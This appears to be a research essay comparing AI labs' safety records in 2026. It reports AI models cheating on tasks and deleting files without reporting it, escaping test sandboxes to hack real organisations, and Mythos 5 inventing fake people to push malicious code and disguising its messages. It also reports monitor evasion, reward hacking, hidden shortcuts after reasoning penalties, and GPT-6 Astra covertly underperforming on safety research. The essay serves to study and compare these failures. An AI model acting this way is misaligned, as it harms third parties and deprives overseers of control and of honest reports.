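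Gray Swan's own cheating test covers 20 models from a wider range of developers. The company tested each model in 25 fairly ordinary work scenarios. In one, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The differences between models are far larger than in AISI's study.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
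|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The four open-weight models in the test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. Gray Swan's margins of error are wide. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon is uncertain, though its lead over Grok 4.7 is clear.

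Deleting a colleague's file is much less serious than escaping human control, and a low cheating rate doesn't establish that a much more powerful model would behave well. But cheating may lead to worse behavior. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

### Two models from one company

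Google's models appear both near the top and at the bottom of Gray Swan's table. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. That gap is nearly 55 percentage points, while Neon is only about 7 points behind the best OpenAI model. A customer therefore learns much less from knowing that Google made a model than from knowing which model it is.

The two come from different generations, and Flash is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models, so part of the difference may reflect progress or size. A company's results may also change from one version to the next. In Anthropic's figures, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. A grade based on last year's models may therefore be out of date.

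This complicates the case for judging each lab on its own record, because someone has to decide which models represent the lab. Neon cheats far less than Grok 4.7, while Flash cheats more than Grok 4.7. A company that wants to look good will point to its best model, but it also chose to release the others. The most capable models probably deserve the most weight when assessing the risk of losing control, since a weak model that cheats can do less damage. An ordinary buyer only needs to consider the model they plan to use.

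### Why the order changes with the test

Anthropic's models cheated less than OpenAI's in AISI's tests, and OpenAI's newest models cheated less than Anthropic's in Gray Swan's. Both results can be correct, because AISI tested older models on hacking exercises, Gray Swan tested newer ones on everyday jobs, and the two teams defined cheating differently.

Even for the same two models, the gap can vary from test to test. Gray Swan found identical cheating rates for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on a benchmark Goodhart Labs was developing, Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time and Fable 5.2 about 10%.

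Rankings change further when testers measure other dangers. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's tests of indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working. OpenAI and Anthropic's advantage on cheating did not extend to these tests. A buyer who chose a model for its low cheating rate could get one that is easier for outsiders to hijack.

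Models' growing ability to recognise tests could also distort the rankings. In one scenario designed to tempt models into cheating, peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the finding holds up, a lab could rise in the rankings because its models have become better at noticing tests, even if they treat real users no better.

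### Wide gaps on safeguards, narrow ones on control

The labs differ least in their plans for controlling superhuman AI. The Index's grades for information sharing run from D- to B+. For existential safety, they run only from F to D+ in the results table, though the summary gives the highest grade as C-. Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but graded these three above the rest for their research and support for outside researchers. Stelling and colleagues also found measures against loss of control badly underdeveloped across the industry. Companies described open research questions where they should have described protections.

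One likely reason is that methods for preventing misuse already exist, so a lab can improve its safeguards by putting more money and effort into them. Nobody yet has a proven way to control a system far more capable than its makers, so a conscientious lab can't get better control than its rivals just by spending more. Greater care would show up in a lab's research, which earns some credit in the Index. The labs' records are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that all labs are unfit when the risk is misuse than when it is loss of control.

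The grades may hide some variation at the low end, because an F covers everything from no effort to a poor one. Meta and xAI both received an F for existential safety, yet reviewers welcomed Meta's new provisions on loss of control and found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. A finer scale might give the two companies different grades while still showing that neither is close to having an adequate plan.

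Outsiders know least about the risk of theft. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess what companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Using only published evidence, Wang and colleagues gave 16 companies an average score of 17% on their commitment to protect model weights. Eleven, including Meta, scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, each meeting two of the three indicators. None of these testers tried to break into a lab, and there is no comparable public test of whether the companies with the strongest safeguards are also the hardest to steal from.

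## What the American labs did when safety was costly

Outsiders can test a model, but they can judge the company behind it only by what it does when being careful means giving something up. All five American labs have now been in that position. To judge each lab, we need to know what it gave up, who discovered its failures and told the public, and what it changed afterwards.

### Holding back a model

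By April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, with unprecedented hacking ability. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model found thousands of unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance, sometimes for under $50 a run. Anthropic let certain customers use the model but did not put it on general sale. In June it released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, to the public.

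By restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave up about two months of wider sales. That is a real sacrifice in a close race, but the company kept most of the model's other benefits. Anthropic wrote in a risk report that its staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data, although they had seen it misbehave to finish difficult tasks. Keeping a model from the public protects against criminal misuse, but it does much less to prevent loss of control, because the company that built the model is already using it internally.

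OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" cybersecurity threshold, the higher of the two levels in its framework, and released the model on 3 September with safeguards. It reasoned that it had to guard against both malicious users and unauthorised acts by the model. Anthropic's release of Fable 5 also relied on safeguards, so the two companies' policies on dangerous hacking ability ended up more alike than their reputations suggest.

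Anthropic also made sacrifices that customers couldn't see. In February 2026 it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for practising tasks, because the model had begun to game those rewards. In April it froze all changes to its practice tasks for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of the tasks. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while its product teams paused most new features.

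Anthropic published these figures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) at the end of August, when it badly needed to look careful. Better security also protects the company's own property. But Anthropic made these sacrifices months before it discovered and disclosed the incidents that embarrassed it in July, so they were not a response to bad publicity.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have made no comparable sacrifice in public, which may be partly because they have had less opportunity. Meta introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, in October 2026. The following month Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, scored the standard version at 44 on its index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. A lab that trails by that much has little safety reason to hold a model back, since anyone who wants dangerous help can look for it in a stronger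 one. Meta's decision to release Muse Wonder is therefore weak evidence of whether it would make a sacrifice for safety.

### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic's clearest sacrifice was a Pentagon contract. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic would not let the military use it for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Within a day OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and in September a senior official confirmed that the label still applied.

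Anthropic's refusal is strong evidence by the standards of costly signalling, because the company had stated its limits, could have avoided the penalty by giving way, and still hadn't given way six months later. But it bears only indirectly on civilisation-scale risk. A company that is willing to lose a contract over a principle might also delay a dangerous model, but the delay could cost it far more.

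The refusal was also narrow, because Anthropic objected to two uses of its models and not to military work as such. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised it for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. When journalists pressed Amodei about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use had not crossed the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. Both statements may be true, but a company that doesn't know how a customer used its model can't check whether the customer respected its limits.

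The labs have become more alike on military work in general. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military applications. Between 2024 and 2026 they gradually dropped those bans and, like xAI, began seeking defence partnerships.

### Break-ins that the victims had missed

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during a test of hacking skill, several of its models had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

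Two days later Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment, had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious code that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

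The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it was attacking a live system and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected the same but then convinced itself otherwise. The newest, an unreleased research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped.

In August, while gathering records for an outside review by METR, Anthropic's staff found a batch of runs that their search had missed. It contained a fourth break-in, which had gone undetected since January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company then widened its search to about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. The scale of the search is reassuring, although the company was using its own model to look for that model's misconduct.

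AISI uncovered the most alarming case after its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. They found that Mythos 5, while attempting a hacking exercise, had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It had invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI told the public a week later. It found no resulting real-world harm.

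Mythos 5 had also edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless, and one agent had left offers of help that later agents found and used. When Anthropic assessed its own four break-ins in September, it was reassured that Claude had never tried to conceal its actions or coordinate with other agents. That was true of those four cases, but the assessment did not cover AISI's cases.

Claude also overstepped outside hacking exercises. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had run commands on someone else's server, submitted sensitive forms and worked around restrictions on data. Some cases involved websites belonging to US federal, state or local government agencies. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description,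 according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic considered the real-world impact of all these cases minimal. The Philadelphia police, who had received the tip in July, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Meta's case became public through the news site The Information, which reported that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. Reuters relayed the report on 5 August, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) lists the Reuters story among the summer's incidents.

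| What happened | Who noticed | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face | Apparently Hugging Face | OpenAI announced it |
| Claude models broke into four organisations | Anthropic, after OpenAI's announcement | Anthropic announced it |
| Mythos 5 attacked a real software project | AISI | AISI announced it |
| Claude misused real websites | Anthropic | Anthropic announced it |
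| A Meta model hacked another company | Not publicly known | The Information reported it |

The first entry includes "apparently" because it is based on Anthropic's comparison of the two companies' incidents. One difference Anthropic listed was that its victims did not notice, which implies that Hugging Face did.

### Flattering first accounts

Anthropic's view of its own incidents became harsher over the summer. On 30 July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend). It also listed several differences from OpenAI's breach, including that Claude had used an open connection while OpenAI's models had found a new way out of a sealed environment. It saw a hopeful pattern in the newest model having stopped.

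By the end of August the company had named two alignment failures. One was motivated reasoning, since the models may have interpreted the evidence in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was recklessness in pursuit of a narrow goal. In September Anthropic reported an experiment in which it altered the record of the Mythos 5 break-in to make it clearer that the setting was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked.

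AISI's researchers reached a similar conclusion about their own incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated replays the model often attacked even where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. This makes it hard to attribute all the attacks to confusion about whether the test was real. The researchers found similar results in other providers' models, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

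Newer models behaved better in these replays, but nobody has established why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether the cause is better training or a growing awareness of being tested. Better training would mean Anthropic has fixed part of the problem, but if the models behaved better because they recognized the tests, a similar incident could still happen in real use.

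In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. But when AISI ran Astra through simulated hacking exercises before its release, the model made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings can be correct, since OpenAI was describing its tests as a whole. AISI's exercises resembled the conditions of the summer's break-ins, however, so they deserve more weight in judging whether OpenAI had solved that problem.

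OpenAI also published unwelcome findings. It disclosed that Astra, when testers told it to try, could evade the monitors that read its written reasoning. Six days after releasing the model, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that the absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable across settings.

### Pauses and repairs

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that the company paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face breach. The pause covered some reinforcement learning and was to last two weeks. OpenAI announced it on 18 August and released GPT-6 Astra 16 days later, so any delay to its main product was probably short.

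The second pause went further. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Stopping its most valuable work for eleven days was a substantial sacrifice, and OpenAI made it over a smaller event than the Hugging Face breach. But a second escape within about two months suggests that the repairs after the first were incomplete.

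OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and has a central system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review is roughly what one of its critics, the Future of Life Institute, had requested in July, when it asked OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before staff began using a model widely.

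OpenAI's attitude to outside obligations is less clear. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, that he wanted one, and that other labs lacked one too. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals to require outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A lab that discloses voluntarily but resists a duty to disclose can stop whenever disclosure becomes too damaging.

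Anthropic's repairs resembled OpenAI's. It paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of their reinforcement learning. It built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to follow common rules, such as checking before each test that the environment is sealed and that the task can be solved. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations in October.

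Anthropic admitted that its large security effort in the spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran. AISI, a government body with no product to sell, made a similar mistake. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and turned off the developer's filters, which was common practice, and it admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. Private ownership therefore can't fully explain the failure.

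### Errors that only an insider could have found

Some disclosures reveal more about a company's candour than the break-ins do, because no victim or outside tester could have forced them. Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and most try not to reward or punish what the model writes there, because it might learn to hide its intentions. In October 2026 Google disclosed in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that it had accidentally broken this rule, because a penalty for taking shortcuts had also affected the reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

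Anthropic had reported the same kind of accident in August. Several software faults had exposed its models' written reasoning to training in a fraction of its runs. Its human reviewers had also sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed practice tasks as false alarms, which left those tasks in use too long.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own practice tasks that were open to cheating, to see what effect such tasks can have. In simulations, the model attacked other computer systems, tampered with its own rewards and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave as much in the same simulations. The experiment supports the company's claim that its work on practice tasks was worth the cost. It also shows how much could go wrong at a lab that doesn't check its tasks, and outsiders cannot tell which labs do.

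OpenAI made perhaps the most awkward admission when it reported, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as research into making models more capable. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no such gap. The company's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and its researchers did not find the exact cause.

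The drop coincided with the model's ethical doubts. OpenAI thought that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. But secretly doing a job badly is more troubling, especially for labs that hope AI systems will help work out how to control their successors. OpenAI published this finding while it was selling the model, even though the finding damages confidence in that plan and in the company's own monitoring.

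Google's disclosure also improves on its earlier conduct. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card, its equivalent of a system card, and published a short one about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking a safety pledge it made at an international summit in Seoul. Since then Google has extended its safety framework to cover misaligned models and the use of models inside the company. The Future of Life Institute still counts Google DeepMind, with OpenAI and xAI, among the companies whose reassuring public messages don't match their commercial conduct or their stance on legislation.

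### Meta's critics and xAI's silence

Meta's newer safety framework gives more detail on which risks the company looks for and how harm might occur. Meta also pays outsiders who report flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. These changes helped it rise from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's index. The framework still has no mechanism for auditing whether Meta follows it.

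Meta's treatment of critics may weaken its other safeguards. The institute gave the company's written whistleblowing policy reasonable marks but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. In 2025 Meta went to arbitration to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive, from promoting a critical memoir. Her case was mostly about matters other than AI, but it might well discourage an engineer from reporting a dangerous test result. Outsiders can therefore infer little from a lack of staff complaints at a company that discourages criticism.

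xAI's best-known failure did not involve a test at all. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok on Musk's social network X to turn photographs of real women, and sometimes of children, into sexualised images, which it posted in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Users, journalists and campaigners exposed the problem. The company first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, which left the feature on sale. Only after regulators in several countries had intervened did it announce that it would block such edits of real people.

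Methods for refusing such requests already existed, and the harm was visible to anyone with an account. The slow response is therefore fair evidence about xAI's priorities, although it reveals little about how well the company could prevent rarer and more technical dangers.

xAI apparently had no meaningful safety team, and the institute found no continuing work on existential safety there. The company's framework has thresholds but no procedure for deciding whether to release a model that crosses one. xAI was also the only one of the five American labs that did not answer the institute's survey, though Z.ai, a smaller Chinese developer, did. The survey asked about matters such as whistleblowing policies and safety teams, which a company has less reason to keep quiet about than its security.

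### Why counting incidents misleads

By a simple count, Anthropic has the worst record of the five, and Google DeepMind and xAI have no known break-ins at all. But the number of incidents on a lab's public record depends on three things:

public incidents = real incidents × share that someone finds × share of those that someone publishes.

A lab can lower its total of reported incidents by preventing incidents, not looking for them or not disclosing them, so comparing labs by that total can be misleading.

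| Invented example | Real incidents | Share found | Share of those published | Public incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 20 | 90% | 100% | 18 |
| Lab B | 60 | 20% | 50% | 6 |

Lab B has three times as many incidents as Lab A and a public record one-third as long.

Anthropic's break-ins are a real example of the same effect. The first happened in January, but Anthropic's public record included none of them before OpenAI's announcement in July. A first search found three incidents, and a fourth was discovered by chance. The victims Anthropic contacted hadn't noticed the break-ins, so without the search the record might still show none. If Google or xAI has never searched in this way, its clean record is very weak evidence that its agents have stayed within their limits. Gray Swan's tests give some reason to suspect they haven't, since Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 each cheated in more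 than half of their test runs. It would be slightly surprising if no agent from either company had ever overstepped its limits on a real system.

Turning counts into rates doesn't solve the problem, because the rate depends on the conditions of the test. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or more than one in five, which is almost 5,000 times Anthropic's rate. Anthropic's figure covers only break-ins, across a wide range of hacking tests in which Claude could have got online, while AISI's covers any unsanctioned action by one model in a single evaluation with internet access deliberately switched on.

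Better comparisons come from a single tester who treats several labs' models alike. AISI's 122 runs covered seven models, including 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Only one of those 35 runs included unsanctioned actions, two of the 19 that AISI catalogued. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17. If the runs had been independent, chance would produce a split at least this unfavourable to Mythos 5 only about 2% of the time. They weren't fully independent, because some agents picked up what others had left behind, and most of the actions belonged to one long episode. The comparison still suggests that Mythos 5 behaved worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in this setting, and the later replays also suggest this.

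### Which differences remain

Adjusting for how much each lab discloses changes the reasons for the ranking more than the ranking itself. Anthropic and OpenAI stand out because they searched for their own failures or published findings that hurt them, and because each stopped valuable work at least once. Google DeepMind's account of its training error puts it closer to them than to Meta and xAI. These comparisons don't depend on how many incidents each company had.

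Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms also still counts as evidence after the correction, because nobody had to search a log to learn of it and the Pentagon had no interest in making Anthropic look good. It is the strongest evidence that one lab will accept a loss that a close rival avoided. OpenAI's pause in September is probably the nearest equivalent at another lab.

xAI's low standing also survives, for a different reason. Missing evidence usually says little about a company that publishes little. It says more when someone has asked for the evidence directly and the company hasn't replied, and xAI's handling of the Grok images doesn't rely on missing evidence at all. Meta is harder to place. Its documents have improved, but the public learned of its known break-in from journalists.

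Careful companies don't always have well-behaved models. Anthropic has the best record among the five of making sacrifices for safety, yet its model carried out the summer's most deceptive known attack on real people. An employee choosing where to work may care most about the company's choices, but someone worried about loss of control should give at least as much weight to the model's behaviour.

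### Failures that recur

No single kind of accident is publicly known to have happened at all five labs. Models broke into real systems during tests at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Training accidentally affected models' written reasoning at Anthropic and Google. Järviniemi and colleagues found models from several providers justifying attacks with invalid reasoning, which suggests the underlying weakness is more widespread than the public incidents indicate.

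All five do share a habit of adding protection after a failure has made the need obvious. OpenAI and Anthropic cut off internet access after their models misused it, Google strengthened its documentation after critics complained, and xAI restricted Grok's images after millions of them appeared. Meta, as far as anyone outside can tell, still has no audit that would find such a failure first. Most industries became safe by learning from accidents, but that works only while the accidents are small enough to survive.

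Each lab also decides largely for itself what to look for, when to stop and how much to publish. Even Anthropic, the most forthcoming of them, chose when to disclose its training problems from the spring, and did so in August, after the break-ins had drawn attention to them. Several labs' leaders have said they would support a general pause, but the Future of Life Institute points out that none has committed to pausing first.

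In the worst of these cases, none of the labs' protections stopped the attack. AISI had switched off Anthropic's filters for the test, and AISI's monitoring raised an alert only after Mythos 5 had begun approaching strangers. The malicious code stayed out of the project because its maintainer, who had no part in the test, reviewed the code and rejected it.

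## Whether Chinese developers form a class of their own

It makes sense to judge Chinese AI developers together if their records resemble one another and differ from those of labs elsewhere. American debates about AI often treat them as one careless group. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, counts at least seven whose systems it considers a serious national security challenge. Its report, *Red Lines*, cites a finding that DeepSeek's agents were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions, but DeepSeek is only one of the seven.

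### Four companies' records

| | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Z.ai | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index grade, December 2025 | D | D- | D | not graded |
| Index grade, July 2026 | F | D- | D- | not graded |
| Published safety framework | no | no | no | not assessed |
| Answered the Index's survey | no | no | yes | not assessed |
| Recent flagship models | open-weight | some open, some closed | open-weight | open-weight |

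The Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote of each of the three graded Chinese companies that its rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment". In the December edition they had praised practices that Chinese rules require or encourage, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. Following such rules makes users safer, but it reveals little about what a company would do in areas the law doesn't cover. On existential safety, the reviewers called complete deference to government guidance "complete passivity".

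DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba work under the same laws, so the laws can't explain why DeepSeek scored about 0.4 points below the other two. Z.ai was more open than its Chinese peers and had some arrangements for responding to incidents. Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and did better on safety benchmarks than the reviewers expected. The reviewers listed no comparable progress at DeepSeek.

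Even Z.ai disclosed little. When it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published coding results but no scores for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). American labs usually publish such results in a system card.

xAI, an American company, and Mistral, a European one, also failed. Mistral came last even though the European Union is a leader in AI safety regulation. The three Chinese companies average 0.74 on the Index's scale, while Meta, xAI and Mistral average 0.77. The difference between China and the West comes almost entirely from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have no Chinese equivalent in the Index. Knowing only that a lab is Chinese is therefore enough to expect a low grade, but knowing only that it is Western helps little, because Western grades range from 0.33 to 2.66.

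### What Chinese law requires

China regulates AI through several sets of rules, and a general AI law exists only in experts' drafts. Interim measures that took effect in August 2023 require a company to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms with the authorities if it offers the public a generative AI service that could sway opinion. Once the service is running, the company must label AI-generated content and report incidents. The measures don't cover a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they leave out much internal use, where a lab's strongest models usually are.

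Regulators wrote these duties mainly with unlawful or politically unwelcome content in mind. The duties don't require a developer to stop when its model could help someone make a pathogen, or to show that it can control a model before training a stronger one. In late 2025 CAICT, a state-affiliated think tank, ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. Official interest has grown since then. *AI Safety in China* (2026) reported in September that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the use of AI in biology. A standards body also issued a third version of its AI safety governance framework that month, but the framework doesn't bind companies.

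The government has considered controlling the release of models more directly. In July 2026 officials met AI companies to discuss export restrictions or licences that might cover open-weight models as well as closed ones (RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026)). Draft controls that followed in October would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. Concordia AI's analysts concluded that the draft would not end open-weight releases. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* infers from the government's conduct so far that it did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. So in practice each company has decided for itself whether to publish its weights.

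### Promises without a public check

Chinese developers began signing AI Safety Commitments at the end of 2024, and 17 have signed, according to the state-owned newspaper China Daily. They promised to have testers look for severe threats, to be open about their models' abilities and limits, and to set up internal bodies responsible for security. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that these promises closely follow those made by companies from several countries at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul. Thirteen Chinese companies later signed separate commitments on the safety of AI agents.

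AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, and that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of China's domestic commitments. It also called compliance patchy worldwide. British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge, so failing to keep commitments doesn't distinguish the Chinese companies from the rest.

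CAICT's model tests are the closest thing to an official check on the domestic promises, but they don't measure whether companies kept them. In July 2025 CAICT rated 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated one "controllable", three low risk and nine medium risk, and found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in hacking. But it published most of its results without naming the models, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes, so customers can't use them to choose between the companies. CAICT also recruits participants through the industry alliance that coordinated the commitments, so it has a reason to avoid embarrassing the companies whose cooperation it needs.

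### Tests by interested governments

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has done much of the detailed public testing of Chinese models. The department also runs export controls, and CAISI's evaluations have political uses. After CAISI compared DeepSeek with American models in 2025, the commerce secretary called reliance on DeepSeek "dangerous and shortsighted" (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that a Republican congressman hoped the comparison would help to ban DeepSeek from government devices. The department can also affect when results appear. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security's *Test, standardize, restrict Chinese AI* that CAISI tested an earlier DeepSeek model within a week of its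 release, but the results then stayed inside the government for months.

CAISI's latest evaluation of DeepSeek, published in May 2026, measured only ability and cost (CAISI, 2026), so it can't support a verdict on the company's safety either way. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, while the tests DeepSeek chose implied a lag of about two months. CAISI's figure is more credible because CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results.

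CAISI did test safeguards on GLM-5.2, with mixed results. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak. When CAISI asked it to build working attacks on known software flaws, without saying that the purpose was malicious, it refused none of the ten tasks. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. No publicly available attack managed to hijack it, but it withstood fewer attempts than the American models when attacks were tailored to each model. CAISI also reported that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models, which it would be unlikely to do if it simply wanted to discredit Chinese AI.

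Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, before the company published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. In the first, a model must turn known flaws in web browser software into attacks. In the second, it must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The American average on the first test comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

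| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Top American models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for turning flaws into attacks | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the top American models did so on 20 of 41 tasks on average. But it completed the whole attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards never stopped it from trying. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in. A real company with good security would be harder to break into, but many small organisations don't have that.

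Concordia AI, based in Beijing, runs a monitoring platform for frontier models. It has worked with the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and hosts a safety forum at China's main AI conference, so it depends on good relations with the companies and officials it writes about. Even so, its first report, on the third quarter of 2025, put American models at the top. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, 40% of the models scored above 80 for their safeguards and 20% scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 in every test. Their risk indices were low and stable, while those of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen rose and then fell. On a test of honesty, only four models scored above 80 and 30% scored below 50.

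A Chinese organisation and an American agency, with opposite national interests, therefore agree that the leading American models have stronger safeguards. Their agreement is better evidence than either finding alone. The conclusion doesn't extend to every American lab, since xAI's model was the cheapest to jailbreak in FAR.AI's comparison. Concordia AI's later reports aren't reassuring about any country's models. In May 2026 it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, and in August it found that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

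### Moonshot makes its model worse at hacking

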